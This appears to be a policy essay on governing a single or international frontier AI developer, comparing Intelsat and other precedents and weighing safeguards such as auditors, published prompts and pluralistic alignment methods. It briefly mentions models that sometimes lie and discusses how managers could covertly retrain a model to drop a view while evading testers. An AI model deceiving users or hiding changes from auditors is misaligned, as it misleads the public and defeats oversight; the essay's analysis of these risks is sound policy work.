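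Belfield also thinks CERN is a poor guide to a frontier AI project because AI has far greater military uses. Such a project could hardly promise to publish everything, since anybody could then copy the weights. He prefers as a model the American-led programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies pay different amounts and get different levels of access. An allied AI project would probably work more like this, but it would lack CERN's equal votes and open results, which would have made political interference easier to resist and detect.

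### Intelsat

MacAskill's voting rules come largely from Intelsat, which ran most of the world's international satellite communications for more than a decade. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed Intelsat's interim agreements in 1964. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres. Including the domestic calls helped the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The US began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

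On fourteen kinds of important decision at Intelsat, the US needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote, about 31% of what the other members held at the start. Under MacAskill's plan, if every share carried a vote, the US would need 14⅔ of the other members' 48 points, also about 31%. But Intelsat also had a way around deadlock. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the US could eventually go ahead with their support even if all the Europeans objected.

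Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, which is encouraging, but those decisions were mostly technical and commercial, and everyone wanted a cheap system that worked. Members are less likely to agree on political questions, and one that lost a vote on the model's specification might have to explain the result to its own voters.

American influence in Intelsat also declined. The US had accepted that members would later renegotiate the interim agreements, and the new terms capped its vote at 40% from 1973. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, lost that role after a transition that ended in 1979. A permanent treaty would likewise replace MacAskill's provisional one by 2045 or five years after AGI was developed, whichever came first. By then, though, the US might have less reason to compromise. It had needed other countries to build or permit ground stations for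 its satellites, but a country with AGI on its own territory might need much less from its partners.

Intelsat gradually lost its monopoly to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. Its interim agreements had not allowed separate regional systems, but the later terms included a procedure for setting them up. A ban on large training runs outside the AI project would keep out comparable competitors, unless members relaxed it or somebody learned to build strong models with much less computing power.

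Like the proposed atomic authority and CERN, Intelsat didn't produce speech or opinions. It carried programmes that other people had made, although American officials expected it to affect which media and propaganda reached developing countries and wanted it to spread American culture. Intelsat could transmit both a Korean and a Japanese broadcast about the islands that South Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima without taking a side. Both countries would be founders of MacAskill's project, and its model would have to use some name for the islands.

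## Which safeguards could keep a single developer open to many views?

A model can give both names for the islands that South Korea and Japan dispute, and explain who uses which. A country's only developer could train its model to present competing views this way on every contested subject. It would be harder to ensure that the model keeps doing so when a minister or the developer's own managers prefer a single answer. Some proposed safeguards limit the developer's powers, while others concern how it trains the model.

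### A monopoly on pretraining only

The safety case for a merger mostly concerns the race to train larger models, so a government could merge only that work and leave the rest to competing companies. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to pretraining and safety testing, and requiring it to share with private companies models that are nearly as good as its best. In a fuller version developed in online discussion, more than five companies would do the post-training, build products and sell access. The project would do only the post-training it needed for safety tests and its own research, and would sell nothing to the public.

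Each company would write its own specification, so no single manager could remove an answer from every model. Some evidence suggests this could work. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. R1 had presumably learned many of the relevant facts in pretraining, and Perplexity needed no permission because DeepSeek had published the weights.

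However, every company's model would inherit the gaps in the shared pretraining data, as would the licensed national versions in Belfield's plan. The project would also have sole access to its newest models for a while, and such access is much of the reason people worry about coups. Giving the weights to several companies would create more places to steal them from. The project could keep the weights and let the companies do their post-training on its computers, but then it could cut any of them off. The government could also reduce the number of licensed companies or make them all follow one content law.

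### Smaller rivals and older models

A government could also let other developers train models below a computing limit, as MacAskill's Intelsat-style plan does, with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A rough calculation shows how good these models could be. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and an efficient developer uses about 20 tokens per weight. For a model with *N* weights,

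6 × *N* × 20*N* = 10<sup>27</sup>, so *N* ≈ 2.9 trillion

A separate developer would train a model on about 58 trillion tokens. That model should be able to discuss history, religion and party politics well, so users could turn to it if the monopoly's model avoided these subjects. The developer would still need enough customers to pay for it.

The weakness is that officials would have good reasons to lower the limit. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable and possibly more dangerous model each year. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had lowered the limit for safety or to remove an unwelcome rival.

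Forethought describes another rule, for a private developer with a large lead, that could also apply to a monopoly. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power is adjusted for better training methods. If the leader's effective computing power grew fivefold each year, buyers would be about 1.4 years behind (log 10 / log 5). A government could stop future sales, but it would struggle to recover weights that buyers already had.

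### Published rules and independent auditors

If a developer has to publish its model specification and system prompts, anyone can look for an instruction to avoid a subject. Publication doesn't stop a developer from writing bad instructions. xAI was already publishing Grok's system prompts when Grok praised Hitler. Nor does publication guarantee variety, and the American rules on buying neutral models let a company keep a slant that it discloses. Managers could also publish one prompt and use another.

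Auditors could catch this if they had access to the servers, the training data and earlier versions of the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for a US government project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers, but few have staff who understand frontier AI.

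If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general might already oversee it. That office reports its findings to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security. If officials told the developer to omit a view just after one report went to Congress, the public might not learn of the order for about eight months, even if auditors found it immediately. Officials might also try to have the finding redacted.

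A president can weaken this safeguard by dismissing the auditors. President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

Employees may notice a change before any auditor does. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each technical objection. She notes that it is legally untested whether whistleblower laws protect people who use such channels. The protection most relevant to dangerous AI covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A model's slanted answer about taxes would be very unlikely to qualify, so an employee who reported one would need other grounds, such as abuse of authority.

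### Separating the developer from politics

Forethought also mentions forbidding a central project to lobby politicians, buy advertisements or invest in media companies. This would stop it from using its money to influence the people who oversee it.

American government agencies already work under similar restrictions, which they sometimes break. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Education Department had illegally paid a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its school reforms. *USA Today* had exposed the payments months earlier, so enforcing the restrictions depended on a newspaper that the department didn't control.

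An AI developer could influence the public through its model, so it would need newspapers and advertisements less. Millions of people might ask the model whether the legislature should renew the developer's monopoly. A useful ban on such influence would have to cover the model's answers, and auditors could check them by comparing them with its answers to similar questions about other public bodies.

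A government could keep politicians out of the developer's decisions by funding the developer for several years at a time and letting independent people choose its leaders. The BBC's charter partly did this, but ministers still applied pressure informally. Kalash proposes that the state either take no board seats in AI companies or fill its seats with independent trustees whose only job is to look after the public's investment. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates to help the president choose members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

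The rules for dismissing board members matter as much as the rules for appointing them. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be the closest precedent for a board that can overrule an AI project. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, before the commissioner's term ended.

### An expiry date

A law could end the monopoly on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it. Politicians who wanted to keep the monopoly, rather than its opponents, would then have to win a vote. MacAskill's draft treaty is temporary, but the permanent treaty that replaced it could restore the monopoly.

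Expiry dates have had mixed results in other fields. The Patriot Act of 2001 put them on several American surveillance powers. Congress repeatedly extended these powers, but some lapsed in March 2020 when politicians couldn't agree on another extension.

An AI monopoly might be harder to end, because after ten years nobody else might know how to train a frontier model. Kalash suggests that when the state supports an AI company, a third party should hold the company's safety documents or essential model infrastructure in case the company fails. A similar arrangement could give new developers the weights and training methods when the monopoly expired. But an expiry date could make the developer less independent just before the vote, when it would have a strong reason to please legislators.

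### Several views in one answer

A developer can also try to build pluralism into the model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates three ways of doing this with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the main positions people hold, such as adding many more, adding some with exemptions, or leaving things as they are. Under steerable pluralism, it argues from a priority the user chooses, such as access for people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in some population do, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

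Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers reasonable. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it. Participants also voted on one another's opinions, and the researchers used the votes to sort them into groups. A view counted as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4:

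Score = views covered / views found

The researchers found six views on gun control, for example. An answer covering only two would score 0.33, even if two-thirds of participants held one of those two.

The eight models, which came from five companies, had average scores of 0.35 to 0.41. When the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the models covered it, the score rose to 0.69. This is good evidence that people see more views if they can consult several models. But the increase overstates the benefit of competition, because eight answers from one developer would probably also cover more views than one answer does.

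A bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views, so neutrality can't replace covering many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models people considered more neutral tended to cover fewer views, but they compared only seven models, so this could easily be chance.

Developers could probably improve on these scores. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (February 2026) describes a training method meant to teach even one small model to present several views. But two other tests suggest that coverage can be shallow or fragile. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews written by models and by people. The best model covered 98% of the topics people raised, but every model covered considerably fewer of their perspectives on those topics. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild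 Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once users revealed their own, so people with firm opinions may see the least disagreement.

### Letting users choose a stance

Steerable pluralism gives users more control, but models follow some instructions better than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested whether models could answer political questions as people with different ideologies would. Models playing an authoritarian left-winger followed the "left" part much more reliably than the "authoritarian" part on social questions. They almost never refused to answer.

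An earlier audit, *POW* (2025), found that most models were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing but socially liberal. The second gap may matter to more people, because those positions are ordinary libertarianism. Meta's Llama 4 would argue for a wider range of positions than Llama 2, so a developer can widen this range.

Letting users choose from a menu of stances may also change a model's answers less than they expect. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), instructions to express particular values had little effect on Claude 4 but more on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. Resistance to such instructions isn't always bad, because governments can give them too. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models more readily endorsed limits on rights when a prompt favoured government power than when it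 favoured individual rights. The size of the effect depended on the model and sometimes on the language. Anyone who controls the system prompt could exploit this, so users would need some assurance that their chosen stance took priority over hidden instructions.

### Matching public opinion

Distributional pluralism has the most exact definition. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a group of people *g*, the model should satisfy

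*P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>people</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*)

A developer could train a model to give each answer about as often as the group it represents does. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on American survey results and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. Jo measured how much of the model's probability would have to move along the scale of options, and how far, to match the public's answers. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But training can have unexpected side effects. When Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

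A model can match a population's opinions on average while getting those of the groups within it badly wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still match the overall 50–50 split. The surveys may also have biased samples or leading questions, and they go out of date, as *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) acknowledges.

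Matching public opinion is also weak protection against a government that shapes it. If state media had persuaded 95% of people that a massacre never happened, a model that perfectly matched public opinion would give the correct answer one time in 20.

All three methods require someone to decide which views count. For Overton pluralism, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopted a definition under which a view is reasonable if it has some evidence or if large numbers of people would accept it. They then had to choose the participants, the questions and the rating that counted as coverage. Someone also has to decide which stances a model will support under steerable pluralism and whose opinions it should match under distributional pluralism. None of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by both method and population tested Overton pluralism separately for different countries or social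 groups.

Several developers facing the same choices could make them differently. A single developer could ask a random sample of citizens to choose, which seems better than leaving the choices to managers. The government might still decide what the citizens are asked or ignore their answers.

### Are competitive pressures harder to remove?

All these safeguards face Forethought's objection that checks on a single project are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so are easier to abandon. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

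One reply is that competition also depends on policy, since the government enforces antitrust law and can restrict access to chips, and a legislature could merge every AI company by statute. Competition may also do less for honesty than those raising the objection assume. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one participant admitted switching, like many other customers, to more capable models that sometimes lied.

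Forethought's argument is still stronger, because ending competition is usually slower and more public than dropping a safeguard. A government that wants to merge several companies has to contend with their owners, lawyers and customers, which can take months, while a project's managers could stop publishing its system prompt with a single memo.

Safeguards should last longer if removing them would hurt somebody outside the project. Companies that had adapted the project's models could lose their business if it cut them off, so they would probably sue and complain publicly. Smaller rivals would probably do the same if officials lowered the computing limit. The practice of publishing the project's specification would probably be easier to end, because few people would lose money. But even companies with good lawyers might be unable to resist a project whose AI was many years ahead of everyone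 else's, so these arrangements would have to be in place well before then.

### An order to drop a position

Suppose a country is at war and has only one AI developer. When people ask the developer's model what the country should do next, it describes four options: escalate, continue as now, offer a ceasefire, or withdraw. The defence minister then secretly orders the developer to remove the ceasefire option from the model's answers.

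| Safeguard | Would it reveal the order? | Would it delay the order? | Would it stop the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-only monopoly | Probably, if any company objected | Yes | Only if some companies refused |
| Smaller rivals | Yes, by comparison | No | No, but users could go elsewhere |
| Published specification and prompts | Yes, if the developer published honestly | Slightly | No |
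| Independent auditors | Yes, perhaps months later | No | Not without a power to block changes |
| Bans on lobbying, advertising and owning media | No | No | No |
| Independent appointments and funding | Not by themselves | Perhaps | If managers refused |
| Expiry date | No | No | No |
| Plural behaviour in the model | It would give testers something to measure | No | No |

If the developer ran the chatbot itself, its managers could change the system prompt that afternoon, but they would have to publish the new instruction or break the rules. They could hide the change better by retraining the model over a few weeks so that it tends to leave the ceasefire out of its answers.

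A tester could still notice if the model went from mentioning a ceasefire in 80% of its answers to 10%, because 50 repetitions of the question would show about 5 mentions instead of about 40. But someone would have to look at that question individually, since dropping one view out of four lowers its score by 0.25 and the average of a 60-question test by only about 0.004. A user who asked the model to argue for a ceasefire might discover the change sooner, because the model would have to refuse or argue badly.

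If the monopoly covered only pretraining, the minister would have to approach each company that sold the model. If there were six companies, each with an independent two-in-three chance of obeying, the chance that all six obeyed would be (2/3)<sup>6</sup>, or about 9%. In wartime their decisions would hardly be independent, so the real chance would be higher. The minister could instead tell the project to remove articles about a ceasefire from its pretraining data, but this would affect only the next model, and the companies could add some of the missing material themselves.

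If the law gave ministers no power over the model's answers, as Kalash recommends for companies in which the state owns shares, managers could refuse a minister's order about them, or somebody who learned of the order could ask a court to block it. The law would also need to cover informal requests, since a minister might telephone instead. British ministers settled the BBC's programme about the hydrogen bomb without issuing an order.

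The minister could also ask parliament to ban the ceasefire argument from every chatbot in the country. The ban would be public, and debate would delay it. But once it passed, it would bind the project, the companies that adapted its models, and the smaller rivals. Only a court with the power to strike down the law could then stop it.
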